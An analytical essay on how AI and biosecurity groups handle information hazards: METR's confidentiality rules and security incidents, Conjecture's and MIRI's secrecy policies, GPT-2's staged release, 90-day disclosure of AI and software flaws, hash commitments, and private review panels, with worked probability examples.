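METR applies some of its tightest restrictions to unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may see the model's output or know which company made it. METR gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it refers to. Documents and chat channels have their confidentiality level as a prefix, so nobody has to remember it. Staff also make a separate, restricted copy of METR's code for each evaluation.

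New METR employees practise answering sensitive questions in live, one-to-one mock sessions. In 2022, a commenter on Conjecture's post had similarly recommended that staff rehearse approved statements, so that they could say more than "I can't talk about it". METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one.

METR published a few excerpts from the policy. One warns staff about the titles of calendar events, which appear on displays outside meeting rooms, and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because if they deny access whenever they don't have it, their silence reveals when they do. Under another excerpt, staff may say that a company's published safety framework lacks a particular component, but should avoid saying that no company has a model close to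 performing some task, because a listener could reasonably assume that the claim drew on knowledge of unreleased models.

METR's rules have a different purpose from Conjecture's. The identity of an unreleased model is mainly a commercial secret that belongs to the developer, so METR's staff presumably can't vote to release it. Conjecture tried to keep secrets out of writing, which suits an idea that five people can remember. METR has to store large numbers of transcripts, so it labels them and controls who can open them. Its rules are harder to examine than Conjecture's because METR's account is a summary that doesn't define all six levels or explain who may move an item from one to another.

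### Two security incidents

Information can also get out without anybody talking. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted it twice in the spring. In March, a month after METR described its precautions, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had built the application largely by prompting an AI system, and a fault in it silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

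METR was slow to notice because its staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages, and because the model's developer had granted the credits for free, so no bill arrived. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential data, and METR's investigation found that nothing beyond the one key was compromised. Keeping sensitive access separate from ordinary access seems to have worked in this case.

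While attackers were probing METR's public systems in the May incident, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held data from some sensitive ones. METR took the faulty service down as a precaution and restored it a few days later without noticing the fault. An independent security researcher then found and reported the fault, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had some incidental contact with the same service, but METR found no indication that they discovered the fault or reached any non-public data.

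METR's rules for sensitive data could not protect material stored in the wrong database. Conjecture's calculation also leaves out this risk, because it counts only people who might talk. If thirty people together have a 74% chance of keeping a secret, and their computers independently have a 90% chance of protecting it, the chance that it stays secret is 67%.

After the incidents, METR separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead and introduced a security review for any application a researcher makes public. Few organisations disclose near-misses in this much detail. A group that reports none may be more secure than METR, may have looked less carefully, or may not have disclosed what it found.

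### Rules that outsiders know only second-hand

For most other groups, outsiders can see at most a description of the rules. According to a statement quoted in a forum discussion, Anthropic regards no area of research as automatically safe to publish, weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. Anthropic does not seem to have published the text of the procedure, the names of the people who run it, or the number of papers it has stopped. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has said that it keeps results internal by default. RAND's published forms are more detailed than either, but they were written for biological research.

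### Waiting for the coordinator

A commenter at Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, criticised Conjecture's policy on practical grounds. The commenter argued that someone with a lot of power over a project, but little daily contact with it, tends to slow everything down. For example, a project might finish two months late because the coordinator was always busy, so the team put off consulting useful colleagues.

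The commenter proposed that the coordinator answer questions about sharing a private project the same day, and decide within two days whether a secret project could add a collaborator. A request to change a project's level would get an opinion within five working days, and either a refusal or a plan within two weeks. Outside reviewers would agree beforehand to vote within, say, a month. Even if everyone met these deadlines, a project that added three people one at a time, became private and then waited for the outside reviewers could spend about seven weeks on approvals.

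Conjecture described the delay caused by its process as a feature of the policy. In one of its example scenarios, an employee at an informal gathering meets someone with an idea related to a secret project and fears they may never meet again, but still has to go through the process. This is a good reason to make employees wait before they confide in a stranger, but a weak one for making a team wait to consult a colleague in the same office. Neither version of the policy sets a deadline for the coordinator.

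The commenter also worried that a coordinator who alone knows all the secrets, such as a chief executive, has nobody with whom to discuss the company's whole strategy, and suggested that two people should know everything. This would also help with absences and would only slightly weaken secrecy. If each person is 95% reliable, adding a sixth person lowers the chance that a secret stays safe from 77% to 74%. The change might matter even more to the rest of the staff, because if only one person can see all the company's work, nobody else can notice that the company is doing something dangerous.

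### Recognising a hazard

Conjecture gives its employees much less help in identifying infohazards than in handling them. The company lists five examples, all to do with training neural networks faster, and says that any new project that could conceivably lead to progress in capabilities should start as secret. Taken literally, that includes most research into how neural networks work. Yet in another of its scenarios, an employee may freely discuss an idea that would help safety research and has only a very small chance of increasing capabilities, though the company doesn't say how small the chance must be.

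One defence of this vagueness is that nobody can list dangerous discoveries before anyone has made them. A commenter argued this under *Needed* (Kosoy, 2020), an alignment researcher's forum post calling for shared rules on AI infohazards. The commenter expected that people who knew the details of a result and discussed it with a few senior colleagues would make better decisions than any policy written in advance could produce.

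Kosoy agreed that judgment was indispensable but thought guidelines could direct it. She suggested keeping a list of the ingredients still missing from transformative AI (AI that would change the world profoundly) and rating each result on how far it goes towards supplying one, from clearly insufficient to plausibly a full solution, how practical it is, and how surprising it would be to others in the field. The invented finding about faster training would rate as insufficient but practical, and as a modest improvement on known ideas. She pointed out that an accurate list of missing ingredients might itself be an infohazard. Keeping it secret, however, would prevent the debate needed to improve it.

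Another commenter proposed a simpler test, which assumes that safety research and capabilities research are each moving towards an unknown threshold and that the outcome depends on which gets there first. Under this test, a group should publish a result if the result's ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress is higher than that of research in general. Kosoy replied that the test can fail for a group whose own work is unusually good for safety.

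An example shows why, though its units are invented and nobody can measure progress in them. Each year the rest of the world produces 100 units of capabilities progress and 10 of safety progress, and the group produces 10 of each. One unusual result from the group is worth 10 units of capabilities and 1.2 of safety. Its ratio of safety to capabilities is 0.12, higher than the rest of the world's 0.10, so it passes the simple test for publication. But publishing it would bring the capabilities threshold forward by 10/110 of a year, or about a month. In that month the world and the group together would have produced about 1.8 units of safety progress, more than the 1.2 the result contributes, so the group should withhold the result even though its ratio is better than average.

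People in older fields have not agreed on a threshold either. According to *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, an essay about biosecurity work connected with the effective altruism movement, even senior professionals may differ on what counts as an infohazard, which makes it hard for junior people to learn what they can say. Assessors using RAND's forms at least answer the same questions. An AI group could use a standard form too, and record its reasons each time it chooses a level so that later projects have precedents to follow.

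### Rules for one group or many

A group's secrecy rules, however good, don't stop other groups from publishing the same idea. Kosoy mainly argued that individual researchers and organisations cannot decide alone what to keep secret, because the decision requires knowledge of both AI and how technologies develop, and few people have both. Organisations might already have had internal policies in 2020, but as far as she knew they neither shared nor coordinated them. Each could act reasonably by its own standards and still contribute to a result that none of them wanted.

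The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse supports her. Suppose thirty researchers in three organisations have the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If everyone decides alone, the chance that someone publishes is 96%. If each organisation makes one decision, with the same 10% chance of error, the chance of publication falls to 27%. Internal rules can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but reducing it further requires the organisations to talk to one another.

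Critics doubted that a common policy could work. One pointed out that researchers who disagreed with it would publish elsewhere. This critic preferred a page of advice with a list of trusted people willing to give confidential feedback. Kosoy accepted that the policy would be voluntary. She thought people who pledged to follow it would earn some trust, and colleagues might then show them unpublished work.

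Another critic objected that alignment researchers should not decide what to withhold without consulting the wider AI research community. Kosoy answered that she wanted guidelines for her own research and for people who shared her assumptions, and that the wider AI community was the group she wanted to withhold things from. Her position is consistent if she is right that most of that community's work is harmful. But excluding that community limits what the guidelines could achieve, because the people most likely to rediscover a withheld idea would never have agreed to them.

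Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt secrecy rules like its own so that they could all share secrets more confidently. On a joint project, each organisation's coordinator would have access, and the partners would choose someone they both trusted to settle disputes about publication. The main penalty for leaking would be a ruined reputation. Conjecture thought this was enough for a field as small as alignment research was in 2022, but the penalty deters people less as a field grows and fewer of its members know one another.

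## Withholding whole results, by default or for a fixed time

Conjecture gave each project its own disclosure level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already adopted a simpler policy in 2018, when it decided to keep most of its researchers' discoveries internal. Under this policy of nondisclosure by default, a result stays internal unless someone decides to release it, and nobody has to show that it is dangerous before withholding it.

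The practice began when MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that it would keep some new, exploratory research out of public view at least through late 2017. It wanted to lower the risk of hastening artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to free its researchers' attention. In November 2018, in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI extended the rule to most of its work and set no end date. Staff would usually release a result only if they expected a specific benefit for safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings.

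A default matters most for results that nobody reviews. Suppose a group produces 100 results, 5 of them dangerous, and has time to review 20 chosen at random. One of those 20 is dangerous, and the reviewers make no mistakes. The group releases 95 harmless results and 4 dangerous ones if it publishes by default, but 19 harmless results and no dangerous ones if it withholds by default. Withholding therefore keeps back 76 more harmless results and 4 more dangerous ones, so it is the better default if a dangerous result does more than 19 times as much harm as a harmless one does good.

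### MIRI's reasons

MIRI described its research as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. It hoped to understand concepts such as "optimization" well enough that developers could one day aim a very capable AI system at a chosen task.

The danger was that such an understanding might also help people build more capable AI. MIRI used two examples from mathematics to explain which insights carried this risk. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through a calculation, which shows how large the error could be but doesn't make the calculation faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, it would want to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Publishing insights of that kind might speed up AI development.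 MIRI thought it was very hard to know which ideas might follow five or ten years after an insight, so it favoured caution and potentially very long delays before publication.

This argument is weaker if AGI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how anyone builds it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and Nate Soares, then the executive director, did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was very close.

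MIRI also believed that its researchers thought more freely when they did not have to share anything. Several had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences for AI capabilities they had not yet worked out. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew the conversation would stay private, researchers reported that their brainstorming went further. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its safety only when they wanted to share it more widely. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions, and retreats may help people think for reasons other than privacy. In 2020 MIRI noticed a similar improvement among staff who had moved to quiet rural houses during the pandemic, and attributed this to the setting and the company.

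MIRI also withheld early results because they are of little use to outsiders. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could explain it only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could reasonably wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce it to a few equations. Machine learning researchers were not using the theories MIRI had already published, and many readers had misunderstood why MIRI worked on them. Explaining unfinished ideas would also leave less time to develop them.

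Finally, MIRI expected to make better decisions later, when it would know more about what an insight led to and who could be trusted with it. It could then choose between publishing to everyone and telling only another closed research group. Soares acknowledged that waiting gives others less time to build on the result and may lead them to waste effort rediscovering it.

Only the argument about capabilities concerns danger, and a group doing harmless work could accept everything else on the list. The researchers' inhibition did come from a fear of danger, but removing that inhibition would help them even if the fear was groundless, and MIRI said that some of these worries had turned out to be "paranoid or silly". So outsiders can't infer from MIRI's silence about a result that anyone there thought it was dangerous.

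Early results can be both useless to outsiders and dangerous if an idea that is obscure now becomes powerful after years of refinement. Their uselessness is a reason not to spend months writing a paper, but it doesn't justify refusing to show rough notes to the few outsiders who want them. Only the danger or the benefits of privacy could justify that refusal.

### The costs, and an exception for one researcher

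MIRI expected the policy to have significant drawbacks. With less work to share, it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations and find people worth hiring. It would benefit less from helping outside researchers progress faster, and get fewer insights and less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also create extra practical work and strain social relationships.

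The institute planned to offset some of the damage to hiring and was not very worried about slowing down outside researchers. It expected to bear the remaining drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it had more money and no longer saw outreach as its particular strength. On balance, it predicted that secrecy would speed up its research significantly.

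MIRI made an exception to the default for Evan Hubinger, who joined after an internship at OpenAI. He and the institute agreed that his research would stay public by default, because he thought he needed to collaborate with both safety researchers and the wider machine learning community. He still intended to review each result before publishing it, but he would publish anything he did not believe posed a meaningful risk.

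One commenter on Hubinger's announcement went further, arguing that if all the researchers on a programme think it should obviously be public, they should be able to make it public without any bureaucracy. The commenter saw the policy as protecting researchers who are uneasy about publishing from pressure to decide too soon, but also warned that because the field rewards publication, people will often judge a result "obviously safe" when the evidence doesn't support that.

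### What became of the withheld research

Two years after the announcement, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the withheld project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Its goal was to find new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to align than those trained by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments behind modern machine learning. Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was still hopeful enough about the project to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to different experiments.

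MIRI did release other work that year. It found two lines of work most interesting. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel studied how to reason when all the hypotheses the reasoner can consider may be wrong. Hubinger published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Most of MIRI's other research stayed internal too, and the institute warned that its public work was not representative of the whole.

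Soares did not know why the project had failed. He suggested that MIRI might have carried it out badly, that the problem might be very hard, or that the theory might be flawed. Secrecy could have contributed to poor execution, since a larger pool of applicants might have included someone better able to do the work, and to a flawed theory, since an outside reader might have spotted the flaw. But the project might equally have failed sooner in public, with its researchers distracted by critics and afraid of their own ideas.

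A single failure is weak evidence about whether secrecy helps or hurts. Suppose, for illustration, that research this ambitious succeeds 10% of the time when a group does it openly, and that secrecy either doubles the chance to 20% or halves it to 5%. Someone who began with no opinion and then learned that a secret project had failed should become only about 54% confident that secrecy hurts. The result counts slightly more against the policy because MIRI had predicted a significant speed-up, and Soares said that slow progress was part of the reason for giving up.

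Whether secrecy prevented any harm is even harder to answer. If the ideas did not work as a foundation for safe AI, they may not have been much use for building dangerous AI either, though a failed theory can contain a useful part. Someone would have to read the research to judge this, and MIRI still does not seem to have published it. Other groups know roughly which direction MIRI abandoned but not what went wrong, so they could repeat its mistakes.

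Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful if only because it would show the community the consequences. The community has learned rather little from it. A commenter on a later MIRI fundraising appeal suggested that the institute could, without exposing any ideas, state for each secret project the hours spent, the general type of work, whether the project was still running and any effect it had had. A MIRI employee replied that the institute published no complete list of its outputs because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because of secrecy.

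By 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and because the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. Neither reason concerns secrecy, so the change doesn't show whether withholding results was a good policy.

### GPT-2 in four stages

Withholding can also be temporary. In a staged release, a developer publishes in steps and watches for misuse between them. The best-known early case is OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019, although OpenAI did not set a full schedule at the start.

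In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, its text-generating model, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It published a much smaller version and withheld the training data and training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May, it announced a plan to release progressively larger versions.

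The versions differ in their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. The parameter counts below for the smaller versions are slightly higher than those OpenAI first gave.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model is too open to misuse for release. |
| May | 355 million | Many others can already train a system this capable. |
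| August | 774 million | Research with partners has examined misuse and benefits. |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model is only slightly more convincing, and there is no strong evidence of misuse. |

In May OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions privately with researchers working on defences. By August four partner institutions were studying how readily people believed the model's text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and whether software could detect its output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, presents the gaps between releases as time for this kind of analysis.

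OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. But the scores measure how convincing a text looks to a reader, and OpenAI had also worried about spam, where volume and cost may matter more.

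Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, however, showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. In August, OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its release plans, but it had not said how much misuse would lead it to change them.

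### Copies made by outsiders

OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss publication. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example and held back the larger versions of their own similar systems.

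Connor Leahy, later Conjecture's chief executive, was one of the people who tried to copy the model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, he announced on Twitter that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. His copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. Leahy called his decision not to release it mostly symbolic, a sign of good faith before somebody succeeded in making a real copy.

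Between OpenAI's August and November releases, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling published a model the same size as the full GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. Like OpenAI's other critics, they argued that others could copy GPT-2 anyway and that defenders needed a copy. Their own model supported the first point. They had also tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success.

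OpenAI therefore held back the full model for nine months, but a comparable one was public before then, so defenders gained less than nine months, though still several. The students also built an open collection of web pages to replace the withheld training data, a side effect OpenAI presumably did not intend. People were still downloading the collection close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

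OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat and that a determined group could build its own model. Generated text also carries no reliable mark of its origin. If people had run 20 misuse campaigns with GPT-2 and OpenAI had a 5% chance of noticing each, it would have had a 36% chance of noticing none. Still, finding no misuse is some evidence that there was little of it, as is the circulation of comparable models without an obvious disaster.

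CSET recounts that many machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its results harder to check, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt. By the end of the year, both groups could examine the full model and assess whether the original fears had been reasonable, which nobody outside MIRI can do for its research.

A staged release also fails if the later stages leak. In 2022 Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service, and planned to publish the model's weights (its learned parameters) afterwards. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). That left time for very little substantial research on social effects, which the same paper says takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The paper found no standard length for the stages.

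### Deadlines for disclosing flaws

The developer sets the timetable for a staged release. But when an outsider finds a flaw in a system, the outsider and the developer have to agree on how long to keep it secret. Computer security has a procedure for this called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately so that the developer can fix it before attackers learn of it.

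People who find a security flaw typically give the affected party 90 days before going public, according to Tech Brew. If a researcher reports a weakness in a chatbot's safeguards on 1 March, the developer has until 30 May to fix it. The researcher can publish sooner if the fix reaches users before then, and she may publish after that date even if there is no fix. The deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry, since a slow or embarrassed company could otherwise keep her waiting indefinitely. But if she applies it rigidly, she may expose users a week before a fix arrives. Google and Microsoft clashed over this in 2015, after Google disclosed a vulnerability under a strict 90-day rule.

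The procedure fits AI systems imperfectly. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which covers reporting systems for AI flaws, points out that existing arrangements offer no precedent for many problems specific to machine learning. Coordination is particularly hard when one flaw affects several AI systems. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on its competitors' models, so the finder has to notify all of them. If five companies each have an independent 80% chance of fixing the flaw within 90 days, the chance that all five do is only 33%. Publishing on day 90 would then usually expose some company's users, but waiting for every fix would let the slowest company set the date. *FLARE-AI* cites a formal protocol, Vultron, that tracks the state of a case across many parties. This helps them see who is still waiting for a fix but can't speed up the fixes.

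Some AI flaws have no complete fix. A developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once, but it can't recall copies of model weights it has published. A disclosure deadline for such a flaw mainly gives people time to add protections elsewhere. When the deadline expires, the finder may still have good reason to describe the flaw only in general terms.

Disclosure terms can differ a lot even within one company, as they do at Anthropic. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers reports about the company's own systems. On HackerOne, a platform where companies receive such reports, Anthropic says that it supports researchers' right to publish what they find. It also asks them not to tell anyone that a vulnerability even exists until they have written confirmation from the company. Researchers who follow this request can't use a fixed publication date to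 put pressure on Anthropic, because they have to wait for its confirmation.

Anthropic has set itself a deadline for disclosing flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software that the company has permission to examine. VulnCheck, a security company, quotes the policy as aiming to share details publicly with defenders after 90 days or after a patch is released. These are mostly ordinary software flaws, but they show what happens to a disclosure deadline when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

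Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched a public dashboard of these findings, VulnCheck counted 27 vulnerabilities that had been fixed and published. Another 10 had passed the 90-day mark without being published, and 168 more would reach it within a month. VulnCheck also thought the policy contradicted itself about timing. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the vulnerabilities, about 12%, had been patched. By then it was publishing details of findings whose disclosure window had closed.

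Many of the other 4,458 reports may have been recent, so the 12% does not mean that maintainers ignored the rest. Even so, the volunteers who maintain a small project may receive dozens of reports at once and be unable to deal with them all within 90 days. Anthropic would then have to either publish flaws that attackers can still exploit or miss its own deadline. Sending the most serious reports first, as the company says it does, helps more than extending the limit for every report.

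Confidentiality can also keep a finding from other defenders. Tech Brew reports that some partners with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model asked for confidentiality agreements, and that Anthropic later changed the terms so partners could share important information more widely.

### Proving later that a finding existed

A researcher who agrees to delay publishing a flaw risks that someone else will publish it first, or that the company will claim it already knew. Similarly, when an organisation says it holds important unpublished results, outsiders have only its word. Publishing a cryptographic hash of a text lets the holder keep the text secret and later prove that it existed when the hash was published.

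A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to make two different files with the same string.

The researcher who found the chatbot's weakness could use it like this. On 1 March she finishes her report, *m*, and generates a long random number, *r*. She joins them together, applies the hash function *H*, and publishes only the result,

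*h* = *H*(*r*, *m*).

On 30 May she publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can run the same function on them and check that the result matches the string from March. If she has altered the report in any way, the two strings won't match.

The random number stops people from guessing what the report says. If her report were a single sentence naming one of 1,000 products, a reader could hash all 1,000 possible sentences and see which one matched. With a random number of 256 binary digits in front, the reader would have to try about 10^77 numbers for each sentence. To protect the date as well, she should post the string somewhere she can't edit or backdate it, such as an independent archive.

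Scientists used a cruder version of the method long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the letters of a Latin sentence in alphabetical order, and he revealed the sentence two years later.

A matching hash proves that the researcher had the text, but it doesn't show that the text is correct or important, or who else had the idea. The proof also requires her to reveal the report, so the method suits findings with a publication date better than research like MIRI's, which may stay internal permanently. If another group later published one of MIRI's ideas, MIRI could still have used a hash to show that it had the idea first and withheld it.

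Someone could also cheat by hashing 100 contradictory predictions, waiting to see which came true, and revealing only that one. To prevent this, the holder has to say how many hashes there are and eventually reveal the text behind all of them. A company with thousands of undisclosed vulnerabilities could publish a hash for each on the day it notifies the maintainer, without naming the software, so that attackers don't learn where to look. As each deadline passed, outsiders could check the revealed report against the list and see whether any entry was overdue.

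## Showing drafts to trusted reviewers before publication

In a private review, an author shows a draft to chosen readers, who judge whether it is safe to publish. This can help her decide whether to hold a finding back, whereas publishing a hash only lets her prove later that she held it back.

Journals also send drafts to outside readers, but mainly to check whether the work is correct. A reviewer who points out an error in the invented report's sensitive paragraph could make the paragraph more dangerous, because a corrected attack is more likely to work. University ethics boards do consider harm, but the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, notes that these boards protect study participants and usually act before a study begins.

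In a private review, the authors choose the readers and usually make the final decision about publication themselves. By contrast, a company that lets outsiders evaluate its models may keep the power to block their report, and may use that power to protect itself. Conjecture's plan for outside approvers was stricter than private review because it made their vote binding.

### Running a review

If the ten people who hold the invented report want advice about its sensitive paragraph, they need readers who together understand the method, the people who might use it and the defences against it. The Partnership on AI suggested that an organisation like itself could keep a pool of experts for difficult publication decisions and invite a suitable few for each case. Its suggestions included computer security experts, social scientists, risk analysts, members of affected communities and science-fiction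 writers, who have practice in imagining how technology goes wrong.

Looking for the right reviewer can reveal a hazard, because authors may have to describe the danger to find out who could reduce it. To limit this, they can first give candidates a general description, such as "a report on AI and catastrophic risk, with one paragraph about a method", and then send the text only to those who agree to keep it confidential.

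The agreement should settle whether reviewers may keep copies, consult colleagues or discuss the draft with one another. The Partnership on AI recommended strict nondisclosure agreements, mainly to reassure companies that competitors would not learn about their work. Confidentiality also matters for safety, because each reviewer is another person who has the paragraph and could publish it. If five reviewers joined ten people who already had it, and each person independently had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from 65% to 79%.

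Authors also need to ask reviewers specifically whether a paragraph would give a graduate student in a neighbouring field a step she couldn't find herself in a week, and if so, which sentence gives it. This is more useful than asking "Are you comfortable with this?", which mostly measures how nervous the reviewer is. Authors should also ask what defenders would lose without the paragraph. If reviewers answer in writing before they talk to one another, the most confident of them is less likely to decide for everybody.

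The authors then record which version each reviewer read, what the reviewer advised, what the authors changed, and why they rejected any advice. If they later add a diagram, the record shows that nobody has reviewed it. After several years, a group with such records could check how often its reviewers disagreed, and whether details it withheld did any harm when somebody else published them.

The Partnership on AI warned that researchers may avoid a cumbersome review process altogether, and suggested identifying low-risk work quickly so that it can go ahead. It also warned about incentives that distort reviewers' judgment in both directions. Publication advances careers and commercial reputations, while an organisation may prefer secrecy because it is overcautious or wants to keep an advance from its competitors.

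### How many objections should block a draft

Reviewers will sometimes disagree, so authors should decide beforehand how many objections will stop publication. Suppose five reviewers judge a draft independently, and each has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless draft and a 30% chance of missing the danger in a harmful one.

If one objection is enough to block publication, a harmless draft needs approval from all five reviewers. The chance of that is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the rule blocks a harmless draft 41% of the time. The chance that all five miss the danger in a harmful draft and let it through is 0.3^5, or 0.2%.

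If blocking takes a majority, the panel goes wrong only when at least three of the five make the same mistake. With *e* as the chance that one reviewer errs, the probability is

10*e*^3(1 − *e*)^2 + 5*e*^4(1 − *e*) + *e*^5.

This comes to about 1% for a harmless draft and 16% for a harmful one. The table adds a rule that requires two objections.

| Rule | Harmless draft blocked | Harmful draft published |
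|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 10% | 30% |
| One objection out of five blocks | 41% | 0.2% |
| Two objections out of five block | 8% | 3% |
| Three objections out of five block | 1% | 16% |

The best rule depends on how many drafts are harmful and how much harm they do. Suppose 5 of every 100 drafts are harmful. Requiring two objections to block a draft, instead of three, stops 0.66 more harmful drafts and blocks about 7 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if a harmful draft does more than about 10 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. Requiring only one objection stops just 0.14 more harmful drafts and blocks another 31 harmless ones, so a harmful draft would have to do about 220 times as much harm as a harmless one does good.

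In the calculation, an objection stops publication, but authors can often edit the draft instead. If a reviewer wrongly objects to one paragraph and the authors cut it, they can still publish the rest. A group could therefore let any one reviewer remove a passage but require objections from two or three to block the whole report.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. That is as doubtful here as it was for the ten holders of the report, because authors tend to ask people they know. If all five reviewers always reached the same judgment, the panel would let through 30% of harmful drafts under every rule, the same as a single reviewer.

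Suppose instead that the five share a single judgment half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Rule | Harmless draft blocked | Harmful draft published |
|---|---|---|
| One objection out of five blocks | 25% | 15% |
| Two objections out of five block | 9% | 17% |
| Three objections out of five block | 5% | 23% |

The one-objection rule loses the most protection when reviewers share judgments, because it relies on at least one of them seeing what the others missed. Its chance of letting a harmful draft through rises from 0.2% if they judge independently to 15% if they share a judgment half the time, and it is already 3% if they share one only one time in ten. Adding people from the same circle barely helps, because however many there are, they all miss the danger in 30% of the cases where they share a judgment, or 15% of all harmful drafts. Adding one reader from another field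 may help more than adding ten from the same field.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose ambitious ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. As Ornes recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, they settled on "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, remembered that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there. Many of these researchers later came to fear that immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria. Their unanimous enthusiasm was weak evidence of safety because the people most likely to notice the problem were absent.

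### The consultation on mirror bacteria

In December 2024, Glass and 37 other scientists publicly warned against creating mirror bacteria. The warning followed a private consultation that grew out of a concern raised by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. He had studied the risk with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2022, he described his concern over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he later consulted found one.

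Relman helped organise a larger group almost two years before the warning (Stanford, 2024). Open Philanthropy's biosecurity experts brought mirror-cell researchers together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists, Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times. Through late 2023 and early 2024, the organisers presented the danger as a hypothesis and asked experts to disprove it. "We've all done our best to shoot it down. And we failed," Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist, told Zimmer.

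Asking people to disprove a claim gave them a more definite task than asking whether it worried them, but they needed time to do it. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was at first unconcerned because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind only after examining the earlier steps by which the body detects an invader. Jonathan Jones, a plant biologist, was also slow to take the idea seriously. If the organisers had wanted an answer within a day, both might have told them not to worry.

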